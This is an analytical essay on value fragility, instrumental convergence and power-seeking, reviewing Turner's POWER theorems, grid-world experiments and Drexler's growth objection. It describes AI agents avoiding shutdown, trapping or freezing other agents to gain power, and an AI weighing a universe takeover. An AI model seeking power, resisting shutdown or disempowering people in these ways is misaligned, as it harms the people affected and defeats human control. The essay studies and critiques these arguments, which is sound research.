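*Value fragility* is the idea that small differences in values lead to large losses. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* traces it to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that losing a single part of human values could make the future worthless. Without boredom, for instance, people might replay one perfect experience for ever.

The most formal argument that Carlsmith found starts with two utility functions that agree fairly well over a limited range of outcomes. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger range, where the agreement breaks down. An outcome's top score on one function then gives no information about its score on the other, so it does as well there as a random outcome would. The same thing happened in the choice among 1,000 unrelated options, where B still scored 0.5, but a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing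 to most people. Carlsmith notes that the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future might be, gives a different reason for large losses. If value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a very low score on any one of them makes the total low. In the essay's toy model, five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, while the top 0.1% of futures score 0.48 or more. If Ada valued *a* × *b* instead of 2*a* + *b*, Ben's choice on the straight frontier would leave her with nothing instead of half.

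Forethought also argues that some uses of resources may be many times more valuable than others. Someone optimising for slightly different values could use every resource and still achieve little by another person's standards. In the essay's toy model, the factors are independent and random, so it describes a future in which nobody is steering towards all of them at once.

Carlsmith asks whether these arguments would also make people "paperclippers" to one another, with each person's ideal future worthless to everyone else. The argument about extreme optimisation applies even when two sets of values differ only slightly. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as a catastrophe. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Carlsmith quotes, observes that moral systems mostly agree about everyday matters such as theft and charity, but recommend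 completely different worlds when taken to extremes.

Slightly different people would be in this position only if their values stayed different after reflection and they would lose a lot from the remaining difference. They might instead converge on the same values after enough reflection, in which case value fragility wouldn't set them against each other. Or they might remain slightly different but still find each other's ideal futures good, in which case value isn't fragile between them. Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but also expects that many people would create a future far better than paperclips.

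Even when two goals are only slightly different, one side can lose a lot if the other gets its way. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who agree that pleasure is all that matters but have slightly different ideas of the best kind. If each values the others' kind at 90% of their own, a future full of the wrong pleasure loses only 10% of the value for them. If each considers the others' kind worthless, they are in the same position as the two workshop owners, even if their definitions differ by a single word. Similarly, two egoists can have the same tastes and habits, but each may want everything for themselves.

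Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that people shouldn't trust even their future selves, since reading a book might change their values a little. Carlsmith presents this as a reason to question or qualify the premises. People with different values already live together, partly because nobody has enough power to optimise the whole world. One reader objected that if every newcomer with different values made things worse for everyone else, ordinary population growth would be bad for people already alive, which seems false. This objection is good evidence against a general rule, but we can learn little about what an unchecked optimiser would do from newcomers who must work and trade with others.

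In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws in values could be a problem in an AI that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. But developers don't have to build that kind of AI, and Carlsmith argues that they should aim for something else.

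## Agents with unrelated goals competing for options and power

An optimiser's objective can leave out people as well as attributes. If it leaves you out, your land, money and time are resources that the optimiser could use for something the objective does include. Full optimisation would therefore take all of them, just as it would sacrifice diversity and well-being in the recommendation system.

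The comparison fails because people can act to protect themselves, which the diversity of a news feed cannot do. A bridge-maker whose steel keeps disappearing can lock the yard, offer the clip-maker a swap or move to another town. Any of these could leave the bridge-maker with much more than the lower bound. But the bridge-maker's ability to resist also gives the clip-maker a new reason to interfere. If the bridge-maker might take the steel back, the clip-maker gains by keeping the bridge-maker out of the yard as well as by taking the steel.

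Steel and control of the yard are both *instrumental goals*, which an agent wants because they help it achieve something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives other examples, such as earning money and persuading other agents to do what one wants, and repeats Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Two agents with unrelated final goals may therefore want the same means.

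### Measuring what an agent could do

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put this idea into mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, because each reward counts γ times as much as it would have one step earlier. The POWER of a state *s* is

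POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from there. The average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. An agent in a high-POWER state is well placed to achieve many different goals.

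Suppose a corridor forks. The left branch leads to a room that the agent can never leave, and the right branch leads to a lobby with doors to two such rooms, from which the agent must choose one. If each room's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The lobby has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two. A lobby with 1,000 rooms would have a POWER of 0.999, the same as A's average when it chose freely from 1,000 options.

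An agent that cares enough about the future goes to the room with the highest reward. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The left-hand room gets the highest reward in two of them, so turning right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the side with more options. Being shut down is like entering a room with no exit, so for most reward functions a far-sighted agent does best to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations.

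These theorems concern one agent in an environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In a forum post titled *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Alexander Turner (TurnTrout, 2020) made the related conjecture that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An event is a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would for almost anyone, whatever their goals. According to the conjecture, an AI with the wrong goal would harm people because they were in its way, just as a paperclip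 maximiser and a staple maximiser would eventually obstruct each other.

Turner allows for exceptions. A goal that is best served by doing nothing is harmless even if nobody wanted the AI to have it, and power-seeking isn't needed to explain why an AI that wants to hurt people does so. A reader pointed out that Turner's wording seems to imply that most wrong goals lead to catastrophe. Turner meant only that when a goal that isn't malicious leads to catastrophe, the reason is power-seeking.

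Two agents who each want to drink as much coffee as possible will compete even though their reward functions are identical. Unrelated final goals are therefore only one reason agents compete for the same means.

Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as an AI system's goal. Rewards change a system during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily pursue them. If he is right, theorems about optimal policies apply only to systems that behave as if they were maximising something.

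### When the total amount of power is limited

Studying several agents at once requires deciding what each expects the others to do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos holds the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is then the highest average payoff the player could get against those strategies. If the player's goal is uncertain, POWER also averages over the possible goals.

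Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, the players' POWERs add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only in a Nash equilibrium. A player's POWER is what their best reply would earn, so it is at least as high as their actual payoff. The actual payoffs add up to the constant, so the POWERs add up to at least that much. The two totals are equal only if every player is playing a best reply, which is a Nash equilibrium.

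Matching pennies, in which Alice wins 1 if her call matches Bob's and Bob wins 1 otherwise, shows where the extra POWER comes from.

| How they play | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always call heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alice calls heads 70% of the time, Bob 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both always call heads, Alice wins every round, but Bob could win every round by switching to tails. Adding up the points each could win per round therefore counts the same point twice, giving a total of 2. When both toss fair coins, neither can exploit the other, and the total falls to 1.

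Stavrianos concludes that POWER tends to become scarcer as players improve. This holds if improving means becoming harder to exploit, but not always if it means winning more often. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin to choose her call while Bob calls heads 60% of the time, so their total POWER is 1.1. If Alice switches to always calling heads, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, but Bob could now win every round by calling tails, so the total rises to 1.6.

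The theorem can't show that independent goals become opposed, because it covers constant-sum games, in which the players' goals are already opposed. Measured in tonnes, the workshops' game was constant-sum only once they had stopped wasting steel. When one used steel and the other timber, neither owner's POWER depended on what the other did. Stavrianos called the constant-sum case maximal misalignment and hoped that later work would cover an AI with goals "orthogonal(ish)" to human ones.

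One researcher commented on the post that the result was fairly obvious, since better play by one side in a zero-sum game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, because he had first expected total POWER to be the same however the players behaved.

### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022) tested independent goals directly in *Instrumental convergence* and an accompanying post. They put two simulated agents on a three-by-three grid. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI. The agents move at the same time and can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of positions, or *joint states*. Each agent has its own random reward, between 0 and 1, for every joint state.

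H learned the best way to move for each of many reward functions while A moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze H's behaviour and trained A against it. They calculated each agent's POWER, averaged over the reward functions, in all 81 joint states and measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

Although the agents' rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre, where it had the most possible moves, and A was in a corner. H had less when A was in the centre. A also had the most POWER in the centre, but H's position made almost no difference to A's POWER. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, meaning that the agents disagree about which situations are useful even though their final goals are unrelated.

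When both agents always had the same rewards, the correlation between their POWERs was 1. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with their positions swapped (0.914). H did better when A had more options, because A would use them for their shared goal and was better at using them than H.

Harris and Suo also mixed the two cases, giving both agents the same rewards in some samples and independent rewards in the others. The POWER correlation reached zero when the correlation between the rewards was about 0.2. They warn that this figure depends heavily on how one mixes the cases. A correlation can also hide a disagreement about the best outcome, like the one that led the agent with the railway switches to cause a crash.

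### Blocking a corridor

Harris and Suo next used a maze with 31 cells, which has 961 joint states. They compared short-sighted agents, for which each reward counts a tenth as much as the one before (γ = 0.1), with far-sighted agents, for which it counts 99% as much (γ = 0.99). They also compared agents that could share a cell with agents that couldn't, so that one could block the other's way. The rewards were independent throughout. These are the correlations between the agents' POWERs:

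| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because it gave them a shared interest in keeping apart. An agent standing next to another has fewer places to go, so both had less POWER when they were side by side.

Far-sighted agents also got in each other's way, but one could benefit from trapping the other. A had its highest POWER when H was in the dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner and A was close enough to block the exit. H's POWER was low in these states. Signs of this pattern appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. An agent that cares less about the future gains little from trapping another, because the benefits come mostly in later steps.

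### What the grid experiments assume

These results depend on how Harris and Suo assigned the rewards. Each agent's reward depends on where *both* agents are, so whenever H moves, all of A's possible rewards change. The agents' goals are uncorrelated, but both concern the same joint positions, whereas the clip-maker and the bridge-maker have goals about different things. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the POWER correlation over the 81 joint states would be exactly zero.

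The agents therefore share a decision, as A and B did when only one of 1,000 options could happen. This is a form of scarcity, but it depends on nearly everything each agent does mattering to the other. Many pairs of people or machines hardly affect each other.

A negative correlation also doesn't show that A's optimisation harmed H. Suppose both agents care only about their next reward. H learned while A was moving at random, so it chooses the move with the best average reward over all of A's possible moves. A then chooses the move that is best for itself. Since A's rewards are unrelated to H's, H gets the same reward on average as if A had never learned anything and still moved at random.

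H still does worse when A has more possible moves. An average over many moves is usually closer to 0.5 than an average over a few, so H has less to gain from choosing between its own moves. If H has four possible moves, it gets about 0.67 on average when A has three, and 0.65 when A has four. Harris and Suo found similar values for one position of H in the maze, where short-sighted agents could share a cell. H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction. On the 3×3 grid, if agents may also stay where they are, the same calculation gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6. A strong negative correlation can therefore arise just because H can't predict what A will do.

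The case where H gets trapped in the corridor is better evidence of conflict, since A gains from restricting what H can do. A probably gains because it alone controls most of what happens to the joint state once H is stuck. But this result comes from one maze, and H never learns to stay out of the corridor.

Because H's behaviour is frozen, H can't resist A, bargain with it or avoid it, and these are the abilities that distinguish people from omitted attributes. H's POWER, as Harris and Suo define it, therefore measures how well H's old habits work in a world that A has changed, not the best that H could do there. They chose this design because they expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people. If both agents could adapt, they would also have to choose among several possible equilibria. Harris and Suo acknowledge that the design suits the limiting case better than a period in which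 people can still respond. They also found that the results depended fairly strongly on how A behaved while H was learning.

Harris and Suo describe their results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", though they call their examples anecdotal and report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) objects that studies like theirs may create the conditions in which instrumental goals lead to zero-sum competition, and so can't show that such competition is inevitable. That seems right for the 3×3 grid, where a rule connects the agents by making rewards depend on both their positions.

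### A helper that gets in someone else's way

There seems to be no published replication of these experiments, although Harris and Suo released their code. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test. It puts three agents on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own target cell, which moves whenever they reach it. An assistant learns to help the user and has no objective concerning the bystander. The user's and bystander's goals therefore overlap less in content than those of Harris and Suo's agents.

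Yang and colleagues measure *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions reveal about the state of the grid three steps later. If the bystander ends up in the same place whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. The assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would.

They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. They trained each kind either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's target and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander:

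| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. However, their definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered it equally often would score about 50%. Most of the figures are close to 50%, and two are well below it. Only the 96% figure clearly shows an assistant that nearly always lowers the bystander's empowerment.

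The layouts and abilities were the same, so the difference between 27% and 96% comes from the objective alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When Yang and colleagues let the empowering assistant move any box instead of only nearby ones, the rate fell from 56% to 31%, perhaps because the assistant had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone else.

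In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's target never appeared there and moving the box did not benefit the user. That bystander was no worse off than at the start, so the assistant's inaction counts as harm only when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident.

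Like H, the bystander never adapts. It keeps taking the shortest path to its target even if the assistant has blocked that path many times.

### From useful power to conflict

Even if power is useful for almost any goal, an agent might not pursue it, or might pursue it without harming others. The philosopher David Thorstad uses money as an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

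A defender of the argument can reply that these scruples are themselves goals that mention other people. An optimiser whose objective leaves people out has no such scruples by definition, so the objection is strongest against the claim that real AI systems will have objectives like that. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. That suggests the model understood what people would object to, but a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act while optimising.

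Thorstad also questions whether Turner and colleagues' theorems can predict behaviour. The theorems count rearrangements of a reward function. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but the person's upbringing might never have come close to producing those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime.

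In another of Thorstad's examples, designers add "Dreamland" to the environment, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states would not predict the agent's preferences, and the original argument about shutdown would no longer be convincing either.

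Turner has conceded part of this point, agreeing that most rearrangements of a realistic objective are implausible. Real objectives reward states for their features, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten, rather than giving each state an arbitrary value. Turner has also written that instrumental convergence basically disappears for agents whose goals concern their whole history of actions and observations.

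A better defence starts with training instead of counting reward functions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that gaining power often leads to useful results, so developers who reward useful results may accidentally reward power-seeking, especially when it is discreet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how little reward could produce this behaviour. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward also gives *M*/20 for every step at an instrumental goal, the agent earns a higher average by staying there forever than by reaching the final goal. Such an agent would compete for the means even when it no longer needed them for anything else. But this defence depends on how developers train their systems, so it can't support a claim about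 nearly every possible goal.

Thorstad raises two further doubts about whether seeking power leads to conflict. An agent may avoid shutdown without trying to take anything from anyone. And, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has pointed out, an agent that likes to keep its options open might lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. In Harris and Suo's maze, A gained by trapping H, but H had nothing to offer A in return for its freedom, so this result doesn't show how often a real agent would gain by trapping someone who could trade.

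The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that power is a convergent instrumental goal in at least some senses, but that this may predict less than people expect. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. When one option allows everything that another does and more, choosing it can't make the agent worse off. But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

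Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/4, while each of the rest has a probability of 1/12. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it rules the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which raises its chance of success from 1/9 to 1/4. No single ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

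Tarsney adds that people can have power without taking it from each other. If everyone in a group ordering pizza likes mushrooms and green peppers, but would accept any topping someone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. Stavrianos's definition gives the same result, because it too takes the others' strategies as given. But if people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting anchovies only if nobody else can stop them. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, so that an agent seeking it would also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. When that happens, and how strongly, is an open question.

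The argument is most informative about agents that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would want such power unless they already expected an excellent result or would have to risk or sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative in a world with many powerful parties. No one in such a world can hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking more power usually carries great risks and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

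## The objection from growth and satiable wants

When many parties are powerful, one that reaches for more can endanger what it could have had safely. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, based an objection to the argument on this risk. In a 2018 talk, he suggested that advanced AI could expand production so much that fighting over the results would look absurd. The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* develops the idea. A Paretotopian outcome (from "Pareto" and "utopia") makes nearly everyone much better off than they are now and almost nobody worse off.

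### A share of a thousandfold gain

Suppose two parties split a total of 1 equally. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has 0.15, less than the 0.5 it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same 90% leaves the other party with 100, or 200 times what it had. The other party breaks even when the total grows fivefold, because a tenth of the new total then equals half of the old one.

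The party that might take 90% also has something to lose. After thousandfold growth it can accept an even split and get 500, or it can try for 900. Assume that a failed attempt wrecks the growth, so that the party keeps only its original 0.5. Drexler uses logarithmic value, a form of diminishing returns in which every doubling of resources adds the same amount. The even split then adds ln(500/0.5), or 6.91, and a successful attempt adds ln(900/0.5), or 7.50. If *q* is the probability of failure, the attempt pays only if

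(1 − *q*) × 7.50 > 6.91,

so *q* must be below about 7.8%. A party that values resources linearly, for which 900 is worth 1.8 times as much as 500, can accept a risk of up to about 44%. The table gives the highest risk of failure worth taking for other amounts of growth:

| Growth of the total | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 10 times | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000 times | 7.8% | 44% |
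| 1,000,000 times | 4.1% | 44% |

Drexler says that, with growth on this scale, having nearly everything gives a party only slightly more utility than having a reasonable share. The difference is small compared with the gain from growth, but growth doesn't reduce it. With logarithmic utility, the gap between 50% and 90% of the total is 0.59 both before and after the growth. Growth makes a party cautious only because the party would lose that growth if it failed.

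The result therefore depends on what happens to the loser. Suppose the growth goes ahead whoever wins, and a failed attempt leaves the party with the smaller share, 100. The party can then accept a risk of failure of up to 27% with logarithmic value, and up to 50% with linear value. These limits are the same for any amount of growth, including none. Drexler's argument is strong if the alternative to sharing is a war that destroys the factories, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible consequence. The argument is much weaker for a race in which the loser still ends up far richer than before.

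The argument for restraint is also weaker for a dominant party than for parties of similar strength. A party that is 95% sure of success should try for the 900 even with logarithmic value, because a 5% risk of failure is below the limit.

### Drexler's footnote on logarithmic value

Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that a logarithm describes people's preferences poorly over such large ranges. It treats a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to one from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that how much two outcomes differ in value depends on a person's situation when comparing them. The argument works only if decision-makers in effect face a single choice about the whole expansion, rather than a series of small ones. Few people have ever faced such a choice, because world output has typically grown by about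 3.5% a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes 200 years.

A value function with a ceiling captures part of this. Suppose a party with *x* units gets a value of *x*/(*x* + 0.5), so that its present holding gives it half the maximum possible value. An even split of the thousandfold total is then worth 0.9990 and a 90% share is worth 0.9994. Growth has shrunk the gap between the two from 0.14 to 0.0004, and the party should refuse any attempt at the larger share with a risk of failure above about 0.09%.

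But if the value of an amount depends on how much a party already has, it will change again once the party is rich. A party used to 500 may find 900 as tempting as 0.9 looks today. Any agreement to share the growth would have to still hold after that change.

### Wants that can be satisfied

Drexler adds that some wants are satiable, meaning that people can have enough. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn show how growth could satisfy such wants with a small share of total output. They imagine an economy in which 5% of output would pay everyone in the world $40,000 a year. This would require world output to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, so six doublings at that rate would take about 210 years. Robin Hanson has estimated that after human-level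 machine intelligence, output could double every year or even every month.

Economics textbooks often assume that people's wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life, with choices from $10,000 to $100 billion. Fewer than 25% chose the maximum, and most thought that $10 million or less would be enough, according to the researchers' article for the research centre CUSP, *Is modern economics built on a lie?* Economists responded by citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues as evidence that wants are insatiable. Answers to a hypothetical question can't show whether people who had $10 million would still find it enough. The question also covered only people's own lives, and someone with modest personal needs may have a cause that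 could use any amount of money.

One insatiable party is enough to keep a conflict going. Suppose the clip-maker needs 30 tonnes of steel to fill its orders and the bridge-maker always wants more bridges. If the monthly delivery grows from 100 tonnes to 100,000, the clip-maker can have its 30 tonnes and the bridge-maker can build 9,997 bridges at 10 tonnes each. The bridge-maker could still build three more by taking the clip-maker's steel. Those three bridges are now a tiny part of its output, but an owner who values every bridge equally wants them as much as before.

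The bridge-maker should now take much less risk to gain three bridges. If it would lose everything in a failed seizure, it should leave the clip-maker alone unless the chance of failure is below 0.03%. When three bridges were nearly a third of what the yard could produce, it would have accepted a risk of up to 30%. Growth therefore protects a small party from even an owner with linear value, but only if the small party can do some damage.

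### Goods that many can use, and goods that only one can have

Some goods are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others. If someone invents a way to make more from the same amount of steel, both workshops can adopt it. Drexler expects information goods like this to become more important and to reduce the incentive to fight. But the workshops still need steel to use the invention, and people need computers to run software. Non-rival goods ease a conflict to the extent that they replace the scarce resource or let the parties do more with it. They can also bring large joint gains to parties with linear values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes this point about goods that everyone values at once.

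Growth can't end conflict over *positional* goods, which people value for rank, because only one person can be the richest. In the talk, Drexler suggested that growth could end poverty while preserving everyone's relative wealth, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people owning orbital spacecraft. That would satisfy someone who wants to keep their present rank, but two people who both want to be first would still be opposed.

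A party that cares only about its share has no reason to protect the growth. If it tries to take 90% and fails, and the total stays at 1, it still has half, so the attempt is worth making however unlikely it is to succeed.

Drexler accepts that rank limits the argument, and says the value people place on power over others remains a problem. Part of that problem is security, since a richer neighbour can buy more weapons. Drexler thinks better defensive technology could make large differences in wealth safe, but leaves this to further work.

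### How growth can make conflict worse

The forum post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* classifies agents by how their value changes with the resources they control. Concave agents gain less from each further unit, linear agents gain the same, and convex agents gain more. An agent whose value rises with the square of its resources would give up a certain 500 units for a chance at 900, even with a 69% risk of getting nothing. Drexler's argument applies best to concave agents and was never likely to hold for the clip-maker that wants as many clips as possible.

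AI developers may have some influence over which kind of AI they build. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If it values resources linearly, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. The essay proposes training AIs towards a value function with a ceiling, 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is wealth in dollars. Such an AI would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of receiving the money. The approach fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of getting paid. Nor can anyone safely test whether an AI that is cautious about small bets would stay cautious when it had a real chance of world domination.

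People's utility may also become less concave as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people with vast resources would first satisfy the wants that have quickly diminishing returns, then spend the rest on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns. That might be helping others, but someone could instead want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want to collect galaxies, or want to own more giant artworks than a rival.

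Suppose a party's value is ln(*x*) + *x*/100. At its present holding of 0.5, the second term is negligible. The highest risk it would take to get 90% instead of half falls from 21% after tenfold growth to 16% after hundredfold growth, so moderate growth makes it more willing to share. But extreme growth makes it greedier, because that risk rises to 28% after thousandfold growth and 44% after millionfold growth, when the party behaves like one whose value is linear.

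### Which values would grow fastest

Growth can also change who owns the resources. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can do all work, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest and save the most, unless governments redistribute it. At present, investors who accumulate machines run short of workers to use them, which lowers the return on further machines, but full automation would remove that limit.

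For example, suppose a person with satiable wants and a person with insatiable wants start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. The insatiable person reinvests everything, while the satiable person spends half their income. After a century, the satiable person is about 130 times richer than at the start but owns less than 1% of the pair's combined wealth, even though nobody took anything from them. Forethought notes that patient altruists could benefit from the same process, because patience doesn't depend on what someone is saving for.

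In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether some values have an advantage because of their content. Under the *strategy-stealing assumption* they do not, because agents with good values can copy whatever works for their competitors. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness, for example, can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would and behave differently only when using them.

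Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser would regret the waste, so it and its rivals could all gain by agreeing to slow down. The locust-like agent wants the burning itself, so stopping it is not a Pareto improvement. Carlsmith therefore separates this problem from arms races and other contests that leave every participant worse off, since better coordination could in principle end those contests.

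Other values may have smaller handicaps. Agents who refuse to lie, take time to reflect or have to protect fragile human bodies could lose to agents without these constraints. Carlsmith concedes that picking the most dangerous competitor from all possible values is "a little cheat-sy", since real competition may never produce it. How much an expanding agent could take also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One reader thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would mostly win, and so expected unchecked locust-like agents to reduce the future's value by roughly 20%. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence, and thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, despite the danger that whoever enforced them would become a tyrant.

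These scenarios bear on step 5 of the argument, the claim that agents keep pushing for further gains. Many agents may be content with a comfortable share, but growth benefits those that want more.

### How long the frontier can keep moving

As long as growth continues, it postpones the frontier conflict. Vinding's *The future of growth* describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which assumes that energy use rises by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. The Sun's entire output is about 20 trillion times what humanity uses now, so at that rate we would need all of it in a little over 1,300 years.

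Other stars would extend the supply, and Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ of them are within reach. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out. After *t* years, that volume grows by no more than 3/*t* a year, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. People could still get more out of the same energy, though presumably that has a limit too. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income. They expect this share to approach 100% if technology nears its limits, at which point raw materials would be nearly the only thing left to compete for.

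The number of claimants can grow as well. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly and push average income down towards subsistence. Ten doublings would multiply a population by 1,024, which would cancel a thousandfold increase in resources.

While growth lasts, how near the parties are to the frontier depends on the rate *g* at which the frontier moves out and the rate *c* at which optimisation closes the remaining gap. Output settles at *c*/(*c* + *g*) of what is feasible. If *g* is 3.5% a year and *c* is 35%, the parties achieve 91% of what they could. If *g* jumped to 100% while *c* stayed the same, they would achieve only 26%, and most of the possible joint gains would still be available. But AI might well raise both rates. If *c* also rose, to 1,000%, the parties would be back at 91%.

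Parties already on the frontier still conflict when it moves outward. If the workshops' delivery rises from 100 tonnes to 110, each can have five more than last month, but either could have ten more if the other got none of the increase. With growth, neither owner has to lose what they already have, but each still does better with a larger share.

The frontier's speed therefore matters more for whether people have to give anything up, while the speed of approach matters more for how much they can still gain together. In the long run the frontier's speed decides the outcome, because once *g* falls to zero, even slow optimisers use up the remaining joint gains, unless the parties' wants are satisfied first.

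## The objection from trade and compromise

Two parties can often both become better off without growth by exchanging what they already have. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups competing for the resources of space. One wants to make paperclips and needs planets, which contain iron and carbon for steel. The other wants to simulate flourishing lives and needs stars for energy. If each group controlled some planets and some stars, the first could trade its stars for the second's planets.

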